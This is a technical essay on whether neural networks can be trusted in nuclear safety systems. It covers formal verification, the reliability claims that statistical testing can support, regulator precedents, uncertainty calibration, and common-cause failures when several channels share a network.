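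A grid must stay within hundreds of limits at once, and checking them separately is slow. Chevalier and colleagues combined them by adding layers to the network. The smaller of two margins *u* and *v* equals *u* − max(0, *u* − *v*), which a network unit can calculate. Three extra units can therefore find the smallest of four margins, and a single proof that this margin is positive covers all four limits. Together with other changes, this made verification up to 100 times faster than with a leading commercial solver, and sometimes more.

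Another approach is to find the largest possible difference between a network's prediction and the true physical equations, over the whole range of conditions in which operators might use it. Chevalier and Chatzivasileiadis (2022) try this in *Global Performance Guarantees for Neural Network Models of AC Power Flow*. Finding the exact maximum is usually too hard. In an earlier study that they quote, a solver could not find the worst line overload on a 39-bus grid within five hours. Chevalier and Chatzivasileiadis therefore solve an easier problem whose answer can be too high but never too low, and add constraints to bring it down. On grids of 14 to 200 buses, the resulting upper limits on the error were often far tighter than the commercial solver's.

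A designer could use such a worst-case error to calculate a trip setpoint. The method applies to equations that multiply pairs of variables, as a reactor's heat balance does, so in principle engineers could use it to bound the error of a network that estimates reactor power from coolant flow and temperatures.

Results were better on the grid problems in the 2026 competition, where the winner solved 68 of 69 under time limits that averaged ten minutes. The networks predicted how much each generator should produce, and the properties limited how badly a prediction could violate the rules on power balance, line loading, generator output and voltage. But these problems allowed only limited changes around a known pattern of demand, so they do not show that the networks are safe for every demand the grid might face, which is much harder to prove.

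### Rounding, plant models and missing specifications

Most verification methods assume exact arithmetic, but processors round their results. In common 32-bit arithmetic, adding 1 to 100 million and then subtracting 100 million gives 0. Ladner and colleagues ran into this problem when they checked counterexamples, because a counterexample very close to a limit can be valid on one computer and invalid on another. They put counterexamples that missed the limit by no more than 0.0001 in a separate category.

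A margin between the proved bound and the limit is usually enough to cover rounding error. In the worked example, *y* never exceeds 0.5 and the limit is 0.6, a gap much larger than any rounding error in such a small calculation. PyRAT, a tool from the French atomic energy commission, also allows for rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor. A supplier who moves the network to different hardware, or stores its weights less precisely, should still check that the proof applies.

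Errors in the plant model are more serious. Clavière and colleagues assume that both aircraft keep a constant speed and altitude, that the other aircraft flies straight, and that a turn begins the instant the network commands it. Sasaki and colleagues give an example where such an assumption changes the result. Three tools proved that a network would bring a pendulum into the required position if the network updated its command 20 times a second. A fourth tool modelled the same network as responding continuously and found that it failed.

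Engineers can include known uncertainties in the model. If the correction in the temperature example might be 20 per cent stronger or weaker than intended, each step leaves between 0.4 and 0.6 of the deviation, so the temperature still converges. Wider uncertainties make the proof harder. No range of values covers anything the modeller left out, such as a valve that sticks. Conventional accident analysis has the same weakness, so this is a reason to validate the model rather than to reject proofs about networks. Engineers can also add a simple guard that rejects any reading outside the range the proof covers.

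The hardest problem is the lack of specifications. For images, researchers usually prove local robustness, which means that small changes to a given image do not change the network's answer. This does not show that the answer is right. For example, a network that classifies every weld as sound is perfectly robust, because no change to the image can alter its answer. Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis also point out that the answer sometimes should change, because a small change can move a power grid across the real boundary between safe and unsafe.

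The proved ranges can also be tiny. One of the competition's benchmarks concerns a robot's camera that moves while viewing an object. The winner solved 99 of its 100 problems, but the movements were on the order of a hundredth of a millimetre. An inspector photographing the same weld twice would probably shift the camera by more than that.

The case for this view is therefore much stronger for some nuclear uses than for others. A network that estimates reactor power or adjusts a valve can use physical equations as its specification, and it is small enough for current tools to verify. No such equations exist for a network that looks for cracks, and faster tools will not solve that problem.

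## Accuracy and how low a failure rate testing can show

Testing a neural network requires only cases with known answers, whereas a proof requires a written statement of the property to be proved, which nobody can write for many networks. The tester counts failures and doesn't have to understand the weights, so ordinary reliability statistics apply to a fixed network as they do to any other fixed program. But the tests must meet certain conditions, and the tests behind published machine-learning scores rarely do.

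### Why a test score is not a failure probability

Suppose a network that detects coolant leaks misses 0.1 per cent of large leaks and 10 per cent of small ones. If 95 per cent of the leaks in the test set are large, the network misses 0.6 per cent overall, and its developer can report a detection rate of 99.4 per cent. If four out of five leaks in the plant are small, the same network will miss 8 per cent of all leaks there.

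Test examples also tend to resemble one another. A developer might simulate 20 disturbances and cut each into 500 readings. If a network gets all 10,000 readings right, the result is closer to passing 20 independent tests, because the network tends to get readings from the same disturbance right or wrong together. Twenty successes are consistent with a failure probability as high as 14 per cent.

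A model's score can fall sharply when it is tested on new events, as work on PUR-1, the Purdue research reactor, shows. In *Characterizing Nuclear Cybersecurity States Using Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning*, Chatzidakis, Theos and colleagues (2024) trained three random forests, which are models that combine many decision trees. The first separated normal from abnormal operation, the second separated cyber events from other abnormal events, and the third distinguished between kinds of cyber event. They measured performance with the F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are right with the share of events found. On test data from the original experiments, the models scored 99.7, 100 and 100 per cent. On new falsified signals and network attacks, they scored 86, 100 and 34 per cent.

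The way the researchers prepared the data may explain part of the drop. Each example was a 20-second window, and a new window started every second, so neighbouring examples shared 19 seconds of data. If one neighbour is in the training data and the other is in the test data, the test is much too easy.

*Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023), a guide for inspectors from the British regulator ONR, sets conditions that rule out such problems. Testers must draw cases at random, in proportion to how often they would occur in the plant, and no test may affect another. The system must start every test in the same state and be configured as it is in service. Testers also need a reliable way to decide whether each response was right, which ONR warns can be difficult.

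### How many tests a claim needs

If a system fails on each demand with probability *p*, it passes *n* independent tests in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To support a claim that the failure probability is no higher than *p*, the tester chooses *n* so that a system exactly at the limit would pass only 5 per cent of the time:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*)

For small *p*, this number is close to 3/*p*. A system that passes that many tests without failing has met the claim at 95 per cent confidence. Using 0.01 in place of 0.05 gives the number of tests needed for 99 per cent confidence.

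| Failure probability to support | Tests without failure, 95% confidence | Tests without failure, 99% confidence | Tests if one fails, 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 29 | 44 | 46 |
| 0.01 | 299 | 459 | 473 |
| 0.001 | 2,995 | 4,603 | about 4,740 |
| 0.0001 | 29,956 | 46,050 | about 47,400 |

The last column adds the probability of exactly one failure, *np*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹, before setting the total to 0.05. It assumes the tester leaves the system unchanged after the failure. But no regulator would license a protection system with a known fault, so the supplier must repair the system and test it again.

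Littlewood and Wright (1997), in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, worked out how many more tests a system should pass after it fails one. Repeating the original number is not always cautious enough, because an early failure suggests that the software is poor. For a limit of 0.001 at 99 per cent confidence, they start with 4,602 tests (their method gives one fewer than the table). A system that fails on the 1,000th test must then pass another 5,635, but one that fails on the last test needs to pass only 2,033 more, because it has already shown a long run of successes.

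Their rule assumes that the repair does not introduce a new and worse fault, which is a strong assumption for a neural network because retraining can change every weight. A cautious assessor would not count the predecessor's successes as evidence for the retrained network, and would also ask how many predecessors there were. A network whose failure rate is exactly at the limit passes a test at 95 per cent confidence one time in twenty. A developer who trained 14 such networks and tested each once would more likely than not have at least one that passed. Testing every version on the same cases is worse, because the developer gradually fits the network to the test.

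For systems that run continuously, engineers need a failure rate over time, and ONR does not accept demand-based statistical tests for them. The operating time needed without a failure, at 95 per cent confidence, is about 3 divided by the permitted rate. If a power controller is allowed an average of one dangerous excursion every ten years, it would have to run for about 30 years without one. Several identical reactors could contribute to this total if they ran the same network under similar conditions.

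### Where testing runs out

Two papers from 1993 set out the limits of this approach. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by Butler and Finelli, considers aircraft systems, for which a typical target is one failure in a billion hours. By the formula above, demonstrating that rate would take three billion hours of testing, or about 340,000 years. Testing a thousand copies at once would still take 340 years. Combining several independently written programs doesn't solve the problem, because showing that they fail independently takes just as much testing.

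Littlewood and Strigini, in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by asking how well a record of success predicts future success. If a tester starts by treating every value of *p* from 0 to 1 as equally likely, then after *n* successes the chance of *m* more in a row is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1). When *m* equals *n*, this is about one half, so a system that has survived 3,000 demands has roughly an even chance of surviving the next 3,000. They argued that other evidence, such as good development practice or experience with past products, could improve on this only modestly.

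The same formula gives a much better result for a protection system, because it acts rarely. If a reactor places one demand a year on the system for 60 years, a system that has passed 2,995 tests has a 98 per cent chance of meeting every demand. Nuclear targets for a single system are also far less extreme than those for aircraft, because other systems back it up.

Faster computing has weakened part of the 1993 argument. A small network produces an output in well under a millisecond, so most of the testing time goes into simulating the plant. If each simulated accident takes ten minutes of computing, 30,000 of them take 5,000 hours on one processor and five hours on a thousand. Conventional protection software may benefit too. The University of Bristol's *New statistical testing methods enhance confidence in software for safe nuclear energy* describes a way to estimate reliability from software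 running on simulated hardware, which could allow many tests to run at once. But more tests help only if the simulated accidents resemble real ones.

### The Sizewell B precedent

Sizewell B, a pressurised water reactor in eastern England, was the first British plant to rely on a computer for its main protection system. Welbourne writes in *Safety Critical Software in Process Control and Nuclear Power* that the computer covers every fault assumed in the design. A minister told Parliament that a second, non-computerised system would protect against the more likely faults (Hansard, 1989).

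This division exists because frequent faults need more reliable protection. If a fault occurs once in 10,000 years and the computer fails once in 1,000 demands, the two coincide once in ten million years. If the fault occurs every year, they coincide once in 1,000 years, which is far too often. Adding a second system that fails independently once in 10,000 demands brings this back to once in ten million years.

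Operators and regulators tested the software heavily. *Dynamic testing of the primary protection system* (Tooley and Stokes, 1992) describes tests on a representative set of the equipment, using a test harness built by Rolls-Royce and Associates. Littlewood and Wright discuss an unnamed reactor that closely matches Sizewell B. Its primary system was required to have a probability of failure on demand of 0.001, and the utility offered the regulator a statistical demonstration of 5,000 demands without failure, slightly more than the 4,603 needed for 99 per cent confidence.

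The demonstration was not part of the licensing process, which relied on qualitative arguments about the design and how engineers had developed it. *The use of computers in safety-critical applications* (Littlewood, Bainbridge and Bloomfield, 1998), a report for the government's nuclear safety advisers, explains why passing tests supports only modest claims for software. An engineer who sees a steel beam hold ten tonnes can expect it to hold nine, but a program can handle one input correctly and fail on a very similar one. A network like those in the previous section has a continuous output, but in practice that output can change so steeply that a correct result for one input gives little assurance about similar inputs.

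Sizewell B is therefore a weak precedent for licensing a neural network. A supplier could repeat the 5,000 tests on a network using the same method, but could not supply the readable code and traceable design on which the licence mainly depended.

### The customary limit of 0.0001

ONR considers 0.0001 the lowest failure probability that anyone can justifiably claim for a single computer-based safety system. The figure is an engineering judgement about current methods, and ONR says advances in software engineering could justify a lower one. In some circumstances, plant operators may use a lower best estimate in their calculations of overall plant risk, but ONR's inspectors then assess the evidence for it. Welbourne gives a similar limit of about 0.0001 to 0.00001 for protection systems in general, because human errors in design, manufacture or operation can disable all channels at once.

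A supplier cannot claim a failure probability of 0.0001 from tests alone. ONR's starting point for a computer-based system is a failure probability of about 0.3, which nine successful tests would support at 95 per cent confidence. To claim a lower probability, the supplier must show excellent development practice, and an independent team must examine the finished product. Statistical tests can strengthen that case. ONR and other regulators have also published a common position that testing the finished code is not enough to judge safety software. A developer of neural networks would therefore have to find convincing substitutes for much of the usual development evidence before the number of tests became the main issue.

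Welbourne's account of the Darlington plant in Canada describes a case where testing alone did not fully support the claimed failure probability. Darlington has two computer-based shutdown systems, each with a claimed failure probability of about 0.0001, and engineers demonstrated about 10,000 successful trips. That many trips gives 95 per cent confidence that the failure probability is no higher than 0.0003, but only 63 per cent confidence that it is no higher than 0.0001. The tests were good supporting evidence, but the claim also depended on a formal specification and detailed analysis of the code.

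In recent practice, the failure probability that testing aims to show depends on the importance of the equipment. Walker (2024), in *Case Studies in Operation Profile Based Statistical Testing*, reports that EDF Energy showed with high confidence that one system's failure probability was below 0.01. The tests cost about £50,000 to £70,000 and took about two years, partly because of the pandemic. For the protection system of the UK EPR, a large pressurised water reactor, ONR's *GDA Issue GI-UKEPR-CI-02* records a proposal for 5,000 tests on real equipment and possibly 50,000 on a simulator. At 99 per cent confidence, those numbers of tests correspond to failure probability limits of 0.001 and 0.0001.

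If a category A function needs diverse systems and one uses a computer, ONR also still expects another to work without one. The designers of the Rolls-Royce small modular reactor have chosen a hardwired system to back up its reactor protection system, which ONR considers promising. A neural network in a British protection system would almost certainly need a similar backup.

### Predicting critical heat flux

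Most nuclear uses of machine learning are far removed from such systems, and their developers measure accuracy in other ways. One of the best organised examples is the prediction of critical heat flux. Heat flux is the rate at which heat passes through each square metre of a fuel rod's surface. Boiling water normally carries this heat away efficiently, but above a critical value, a layer of steam forms on the rod or the film of water on it dries out. Cooling then drops abruptly, and the fuel can overheat.

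No complete theory predicts the critical value, so engineers use formulas and tables fitted to experiments. A more accurate prediction lets a plant produce more power with the same protection. A common rule requires a 95 per cent probability, at 95 per cent confidence, that the hottest rod stays below the critical value. Suppose a designer checks a model against 1,000 measurements, and the ratio of measured to predicted values averages 1 with a standard deviation of 10 per cent. The rod must then stay below 83 per cent of the predicted critical value, which is 1.73 standard deviations below the average. If a better model halves the standard deviation, the limit rises to 91 per cent, and the rod can safely produce about 10 per cent more heat.

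The NEA organised a benchmark for machine-learning models that make this prediction. Its first phase used almost 25,000 measurements, made over several decades in heated vertical tubes. According to *Aggregation of Published Non-Uniform Axial Power Data* (2025), the organisers provided common datasets, evaluation rules and blind tests, in which participants predict results they have not seen and so cannot adjust their models to fit them. The paper reports that machine learning has improved accuracy in this field. The NRC included a summary of the first-phase results in its September 2025 workshop programme.

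This is much better evidence than most developers offer, but it comes from single tubes. Water in a reactor flows between bundles of rods, past metal grids that hold them apart, and the rods produce more heat at some heights than at others. A blind test on more tubes cannot show how a model performs in these conditions. The benchmark's second phase extends to more complex shapes and heating patterns.

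*Prediction of Critical Heat Flux in Rod Bundles* (2026) applies models trained on tube data to rod bundles, using CTF, a program that calculates the flow between fuel rods. *Assessment of Machine Learning-Based Critical Heat Flux Models* (2026) also examines predictions for bundles in CTF. Some of these models are hybrids, in which a conventional formula makes a first estimate and a network corrects it. A hybrid is a sensible choice for unfamiliar conditions, because engineers can limit the size of the correction and fall back on a formula they know well.

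### Inspecting welds

Of the uses of AI in nuclear power, ultrasonic inspection is the one where testing can most easily show that a system is accurate enough, because the required detection rate is modest. An inspector sends sound waves into a weld and looks for echoes from cracks. The European Network for Inspection and Qualification (ENIQ), which writes guidance for nuclear plants, qualifies inspection methods through a technical justification and practical trials. The justification gives the physical reasoning and evidence that a method should work, and the trials test it on pieces with known flaws. ENIQ published guidance in 2021 on applying this approach to machine learning.

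ONR's second sandbox used the usual target, a 90 per cent probability of detection at 95 per cent confidence. A network that detects 90 per cent of flaws would find 28 out of 28 with probability 0.9²⁸ = 0.052, and 29 out of 29 with probability 0.9²⁹ = 0.047. A trial with no misses therefore needs at least 29 flaws to bring this probability below 5 per cent. With one miss it needs 46, and with two it needs 61.

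A good network can easily fail this trial. One that detects 95 per cent of flaws has a 23 per cent chance of finding all 29, and one that detects 99 per cent still fails a quarter of the time. A developer who is confident in a network should therefore plan a larger trial that allows some misses.

The 29 detections also support the 90 per cent figure only for flaws like those in the trial, because large cracks are easier to find than small ones. Developers often create extra training images by copying the echo of a real crack into scans of sound metal. If they make the trial images the same way, testing on 29 copies of one crack is close to testing once. To measure false calls, the trial must also include plenty of sound metal, which the tests in the ONR sandbox lacked. At a false-call rate of 2 per cent, an inspection of 5,000 sound locations would give the analyst 100 false calls to review.

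The NRC's September 2025 workshop also included a talk from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory on evaluating automated analysis for these inspections. Inspection deserves this attention because a trial with physical test pieces can provide direct evidence of accuracy without a simulator. A network qualified for one weld geometry is not qualified for another unless the technical justification explains why the difference does not matter.

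### Language models

Language models have no natural equivalent of a flaw or a demand. Staff can ask a document assistant almost anything, and two correct answers may share hardly any words. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence Nuclear Evaluation (GAINE)*, Boring, Spielman and colleagues (2026) at Idaho National Laboratory present a framework for deciding which evaluations such a model needs. In each of four phases (data, development, deployment and monitoring), evaluators can verify that developers built the model correctly, validate that it works for its purpose, and benchmark it against other models. Each of these 12 combinations has an automated version and one done by people.

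The laboratory is digitising the records of 52 historic research reactors, many of which predate any standard classification system. Experts have to review and classify these records before their quality can be checked automatically.

Boring and colleagues also describe tests of MIRACLE, a small language model adapted to search the NRC's public documents. The evaluators compared versions of the model using both automated scores and human judgements, which did not always agree. A model could do well on standard measures and still disappoint its users. This is a good reason to include both, but GAINE does not yet specify measures or pass marks. An evaluator who completed all 24 boxes would know much more about a model but would still not have an estimate of its failure probability.

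A language model can give different answers to the same question, so an evaluator who asks each question only once learns little about how consistent it is. Suppose ten shifts ask an assistant the same question about a maintenance procedure. If the assistant is right 97 per cent of the time and its errors are random, the chance that all ten shifts get the right answer is about 74 per cent. If the errors instead cluster on a few difficult questions, it will answer correctly about most procedures but may give every shift the same wrong answer about the rest. An evaluator has to ask each question several times to tell these cases apart.

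### Calibrated uncertainty and conformal prediction

An accuracy figure describes a whole set of answers, but an operator has to act on a single answer. Developers therefore try to attach an uncertainty to each one. The uncertainty is calibrated if it matches how often the model is right. For example, when a model gives ranges with 95 per cent confidence, the true value should lie within the range 95 per cent of the time.

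Conformal prediction is a simple way to produce such ranges from any model. The developer runs the model on examples that were not used in training and sorts the errors by size. With 99 examples, the developer takes the 95th smallest error. If that error is 6 degrees, every future prediction gets a range of plus or minus 6 degrees.

The method works because, if the next case comes from the same source as the 99 examples, its error is equally likely to occupy any position when all 100 errors are sorted by size. The chance that it is among the 95 smallest is therefore at least 95 per cent. This holds for any network and any pattern of errors, so nobody needs to know how the network works.

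The guarantee has two limits that matter for reactors. The first is that it applies only on average. Suppose 90 per cent of cases come from steady running and the rest from disturbances, and the ranges contain the true value in 99 per cent of the steady cases. Overall coverage can still be 95 per cent if the ranges are right in only 59 per cent of disturbances, when the operator needs them most. Developers can calibrate separately for disturbances if they have enough examples of them. As with statistical testing, claims about rarer errors require more data. Guaranteeing 99.9 per cent coverage takes at least 999 examples, and guaranteeing 99.99 per cent takes at least 9,999.

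The other limit is the assumption that future cases come from the same source as past ones. This can fail because sensors drift, fuel ages and engineers replace pumps. If normally distributed errors double in size, a range meant to contain 95 per cent of true values contains only 67 per cent, and the range shown on the screen does not widen to reflect this. Detectors of unfamiliar inputs can catch some of these changes, and engineers can recalibrate regularly against recent measurements, but neither remedy helps much in an accident that is the first of its kind.

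### Why accident data come from simulators

Nobody can deliberately damage a commercial reactor to collect data, and real accidents are too rare and too different from one another to provide thousands of examples. Scaled-down test facilities supply some measurements, but each can reproduce only part of a plant. Chatzidakis and colleagues note that nuclear researchers typically train their models on the output of simulation codes such as RELAP5, which calculates how coolant behaves. They add that few researchers have demonstrated these models in real nuclear environments, with real data and noise.

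Errors in a simulator limit how low a failure probability simulated tests can show. Suppose a fraction *e* of real demands differ from their simulated versions in ways that matter, and the network might fail on all of them. If it fails on the rest with probability *p*, its overall failure probability can be as high as *p* + *e*(1 − *p*). More simulated tests reduce the uncertainty about *p* but do not change *e*, so if *e* is 0.01, even a million simulated tests without a failure cannot support a claim that the failure probability is below 0.01.

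Conventional protection also depends on simulation. Engineers use simulation codes to set trip limits, and the 5,000 tests that Littlewood and Wright discuss came from a simulator that the parties had agreed was representative. It would therefore be unreasonable to demand data from real accidents only for neural networks. But for a written rule, engineers use the simulation to choose a few limits, and they can add a margin to each. A network can learn any regularity in the simulated data, including one that exists only because of a programming shortcut. If the same simulator then generates the tests, the network will pass them by relying on a regularity that the real plant does not have.

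Developers can reduce this risk by testing on a different simulation code, written by another team, and on any measurements from test facilities and past events. Agreement between two codes is useful but not conclusive, since both may rely on the same experiments and simplified equations. Adding realistic noise and sensor faults also helps, as the PUR-1 results suggest.

### The claims that tests can support

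For a network with fixed weights, a supplier can verify a failure probability of 0.1 or 0.01 with a few hundred well-chosen tests. Those failure rates are low enough for many inspection and monitoring tasks where people or other equipment provide a second check. The supplier can sometimes run the tests on physical samples or recorded plant data instead of in a simulator.

The same arithmetic can support a claim of 0.001, but this requires thousands of independent demands and, in practice, a simulator that the regulator accepts. Nobody appears to have published such a demonstration for a neural network in reactor protection. For a claim of 0.0001, modern computers can still run enough tests. The harder task is to show that fewer than one real demand in 10,000 would differ from the simulation in a way that makes the network fail, and no established method can do that. ONR would not normally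 accept a claim below 0.0001 for any single computer-based system, however well it was tested.

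## Fault tolerance when every channel runs the same network

Installing the same network in all four channels of a reactor protection system helps protect against broken hardware, because a loose wire or dead processor usually affects one channel at a time. But if the network learned a mistake in training, every channel will contain it. A supplier who has shown that a network fails no more than once in 1,000 demands therefore can't assume that four copies will do much better.

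### Four copies of one mistake

Protection systems must meet the single-failure criterion, which means they must still perform their safety function after any one component fails. Four channels with two-out-of-four voting meet this criterion even when a technician has one channel out of service for testing, because if another channel fails, the remaining two can still trip the reactor.

If each channel fails independently with probability *p* = 0.001, the formula given earlier, 4*p*³(1 − *p*) + *p*⁴, gives a system failure probability of about 4 in a billion. But if all four channels run the same network on the same readings, and that network gets one real demand in 1,000 wrong, all four fail together on that demand and the system fails once in 1,000 demands. False alarms are also shared, because when the network wrongly calls for a trip, all four channels vote for it.

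In practice each channel has its own sensors, so the four copies receive slightly different readings. These differences help if the network's mistake covers a very narrow range of inputs. For example, if the network is wrong only between 16.70 and 16.71 megapascals and the four pressure readings differ by about 0.1 megapascals, most channels will give the right answer. The differences don't help if the network is wrong about a whole type of accident.

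### The beta factor

Real channels are neither fully independent nor identical in every way. Engineers often describe the cases in between with a beta factor, β, which is the fraction of a channel's failure probability that comes from causes that disable all the channels together. For two-out-of-four voting, the system's failure probability is then roughly

β*p* + 4[(1 − β)*p*]³

Even a small β makes the first term much larger than the second. With *p* = 0.001 and β = 0.01, the system fails once in 100,000 demands, which is 2,500 times as often as it would with independent channels.

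NRC's *Operating Experience Data Analysis for Digital Instrumentation and Control System Reliability*, published in June 2026, collects β values from several industries. The table applies some of them to channels that each fail once in 1,000 demands.

| β | Equipment | System failure probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Fully independent channels | 0.000000004 |
| 0.03 | Hardwired safety logic | 0.00003 |
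| 0.05 | Programmable safety system | 0.00005 |
| 0.07 | Standard industrial controller | 0.00007 |
| 0.21 | Logic processors in a digital reactor trip system | 0.00021 |
| 1 | Identical software with identical inputs | 0.001 |

The values for hardwired, programmable and industrial equipment come from a Norwegian offshore handbook and rest partly on expert judgement. The handbook also adjusts β for the type of voting, but the factor for two-out-of-four is only 1.1. Analysts commonly assume a β of 1 for identical software, and the same assumption should apply to a neural network with identical weights in each channel.

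Operating experience offers only limited reassurance about defects shared between channels. The NRC review describes an Electric Power Research Institute study of digital failures at US plants from 1987 to 2006. Of 49 events in safety systems, 27 involved a defect common to several channels, but none of these defects disabled a whole system. However, a shared defect does harm only when something triggers it in every channel at once. Safety systems rarely have to act, and for a neural network the trigger could be the very accident that requires it to act.

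### Do differently trained networks fail independently?

Designers could instead use diversity, building the channels differently so that they are less likely to share a fault. A supplier might train four separate networks and hope that they make different mistakes.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) describes the best-known test of this idea, which used ordinary programs. Twenty-seven students at two American universities worked separately from the same specification, each writing a program to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version had to pass 200 tests before the researchers ran it on a million random cases.

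Of the programs, 23 were right more than 99.9 per cent of the time. If all the programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on about 126 cases. Instead, this happened on 1,255 cases, including two on which eight programs failed. About half the faults appeared in more than one program. For example, more than one student remembered only one of the two angles at which three points lie on a straight line.

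Inexperience does not fully explain these faults, because the version by the most experienced real-time programmer also shared several of them with other versions. In a later analysis, Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) concluded that minor differences in the development environment would do little to prevent such faults. Knight and Leveson warned that voting may improve reliability less than the theory of independent failures predicts, but they did not dismiss it.

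*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents in place of students. Agents running on many different models wrote 48 programs in three programming languages. Two or more programs failed together on 429 cases, when independent failures would have produced about 115. Voting still helped, as the average program failed 387 times in a million cases and the average group of three failed 131 times. But if failures had been independent, the average group would have failed less than once.

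Trained models also tend to share errors. In *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models*, Li, Sarna and Lin (2025) trained different kinds of model on the same data. In predicting house prices, the errors of two small neural networks correlated strongly with each other and with those of a simple linear regression. In classifying small photographs, the errors of two convolutional networks, a type designed for images, correlated strongly with each other but only weakly with those of other kinds of model. A supplier would therefore probably gain more from using different kinds of model than from training the same kind several times.

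Researchers have more data on language models. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent by chance. More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors in three models' forecasts. The correlation between human forecasters' errors is typically 0.1 to 0.3.

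Voting can be less accurate than relying on the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3 per cent of questions correctly, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions, but the majority often chose the same wrong answer. Nagao and Machida (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, point out that no voting rule can correct an error that every model makes.

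These figures don't carry over directly to a trip network with four inputs, which has little in common with a language model answering legal questions. But even a weak correlation matters when failures are rare. If two networks each fail with probability *p* and their failures have correlation ρ, both fail with probability *p*² + ρ*p*(1 − *p*). For *p* = 0.001 and ρ = 0.1, this probability is about one in 10,000, or about 100 times what it would be if the failures were independent.

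Networks for reactor protection would also be likely to share errors, since they would probably be trained on the same accident simulator. Starting from one pre-trained model adds to this risk, because networks adapted from a shared base tend to settle on similar solutions, as *Asymmetric Duos* (2025) explains. Some developers treat disagreement between networks as a warning that an answer may be wrong. But according to *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), networks that have converged on similar solutions may agree closely even when they are all inaccurate.

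### Mixing learned and written channels

Using a written rule in some channels is a more convincing form of diversity. Suppose the reactor trips when at least two of four channels call for it. Two channels run identical networks and two use a written rule, and the network and each written channel independently miss one demand in 1,000. When the networks miss a danger, both written channels must call for a trip, and the chance that at least one of them fails is about 0.002. The system therefore fails on about 0.001 × 0.002 of demands, or two in a million. But a false alarm from the network supplies two votes, which is enough to trip the reactor by itself.

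With one network and three written channels, the failure probability returns to about 4 in a billion. The network can neither block a trip nor cause one alone, so the system meets the single-failure criterion whatever the network does. But this also means the network cannot trip the reactor when it alone detects a danger, which leaves little reason to install it. A separate protection system behind the network avoids this problem.

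### Why a network has no natural safe state

Engineers try to make conventional equipment fail safely. The control rods drop when the power goes off, and many sensors send a current between 4 and 20 milliamps so that a broken wire, which gives zero, can't be mistaken for a valid reading. They can then make a channel with a broken wire vote for a trip.

A neural network calculates an output from whatever numbers it receives. Doran (2020), in *Examining Redundancy in the Context of Safe Machine Learning*, notes that most networks have no default "don't know" output. The one-unit network described earlier signals a trip when 2*p* − 33 is greater than zero, where *p* is now the pressure. If the pressure signal drops to zero, the result is −33 and the network does not signal a trip. A developer could add a "don't know" category, but the network would have to learn from examples when to use it,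 and could get that wrong too.

Ordinary logic around the network must therefore provide the safe state. Range checks reject impossible readings, and a watchdog timer detects a processor that has stopped responding. If either check finds a problem, the channel votes for a trip. Any one of the other three channels can then trip the reactor, which makes spurious trips more likely. If the plant bypasses the faulty channel instead, two of the remaining three must agree. If each of those channels fails independently with probability 0.001, the system misses about three in a million dangerous events. Neither arrangement helps when the network gives a plausible wrong answer.

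### Missing and drifting sensors

Additional inputs give a network more ways to fail. The earlier two-input network tripped the reactor at 18 − 0.005*T* megapascals, where *T* was the coolant temperature. If the temperature signal drops from 300 degrees to zero, the threshold rises from 16.5 to 18.0 megapascals, one megapascal above the analytical limit of 17.0. A written rule that uses only pressure would be unaffected.

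A range check easily catches a temperature reading of zero. Developers can also mark randomly chosen inputs as missing during training, so that the network learns to work from the others. This helps when the remaining readings contain enough information, but it can reduce accuracy and does little against a sensor that gives a believable wrong value.

Drift is harder to notice because the reading stays believable. If the temperature sensor reads 20 degrees low, the pressure threshold rises by 0.1 megapascals. Comparing the four channels reveals the drift if only one sensor is wrong. If an alarm sounds at a difference of 5 degrees, the threshold can shift undetected by only about 0.025 megapascals, and designers can allow for that in the setpoint. The comparison fails if all four sensors drift together, for instance because a technician calibrated them with the same faulty instrument.

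### INL's reliability analysis

Idaho National Laboratory has tried to estimate the reliability of each answer from a network in a control system. *An Integrated Framework for Risk Assessment of Safety-related Digital Instrumentation and Control* (Shorthill, Chen and colleagues, 2024) used a simulation of EBR-II, a sodium-cooled experimental reactor. A network used the coolant flow and the temperature in the upper plenum above the core to estimate the temperature at the centre of the fuel, which is generally impossible to measure. In the simulated accidents, one of two coolant pumps slowed down and the other sped up to compensate. An estimate counted as correct if it was within 10 degrees of the simulated value.

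The team's filter, DARE, compares the readings and the network's estimate with nearby training examples. It gives each example a similarity score that is 1 for an exact match and falls exponentially with distance. With the wider of the two settings the team tried, if everything else matches, the score halves for every 4.3 degrees of difference in one temperature. DARE averages the scores of three examples and multiplies the result by a score for the network's performance on the training data, which the team set to 1 for this study. It rejects any estimate whose final score is below 0.5.

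The team tested the filter on 510,000 estimates from each of three groups of simulated accidents.

| Accidents | Correct estimates without the filter | Estimates the filter accepted | Wrong estimates among those accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar to the training data | 84% | 75% | 0 |
| Hotter fuel | 79% | 32% | 0 |
| Colder fuel | 76% | 41% | 0 |

The filter rejected every wrong estimate, but also many correct ones. Shorthill and colleagues say that it rejected 68 per cent of correct estimates in the hotter accidents, but they appear to have counted every rejected estimate as correct. Their results without the filter imply a figure of about 60 per cent.

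In another test, the upper plenum temperature reading drifted upwards by 0.1 degrees per second during a pump accident. DARE accepted 315 estimates, all correct, and rejected 1,310 wrong estimates and 376 correct ones. This is a good result for a simple method, but it covers only one drifting sensor in one accident. A drifting sensor could produce readings that match a different familiar condition, and the filter would have no basis for rejecting them.

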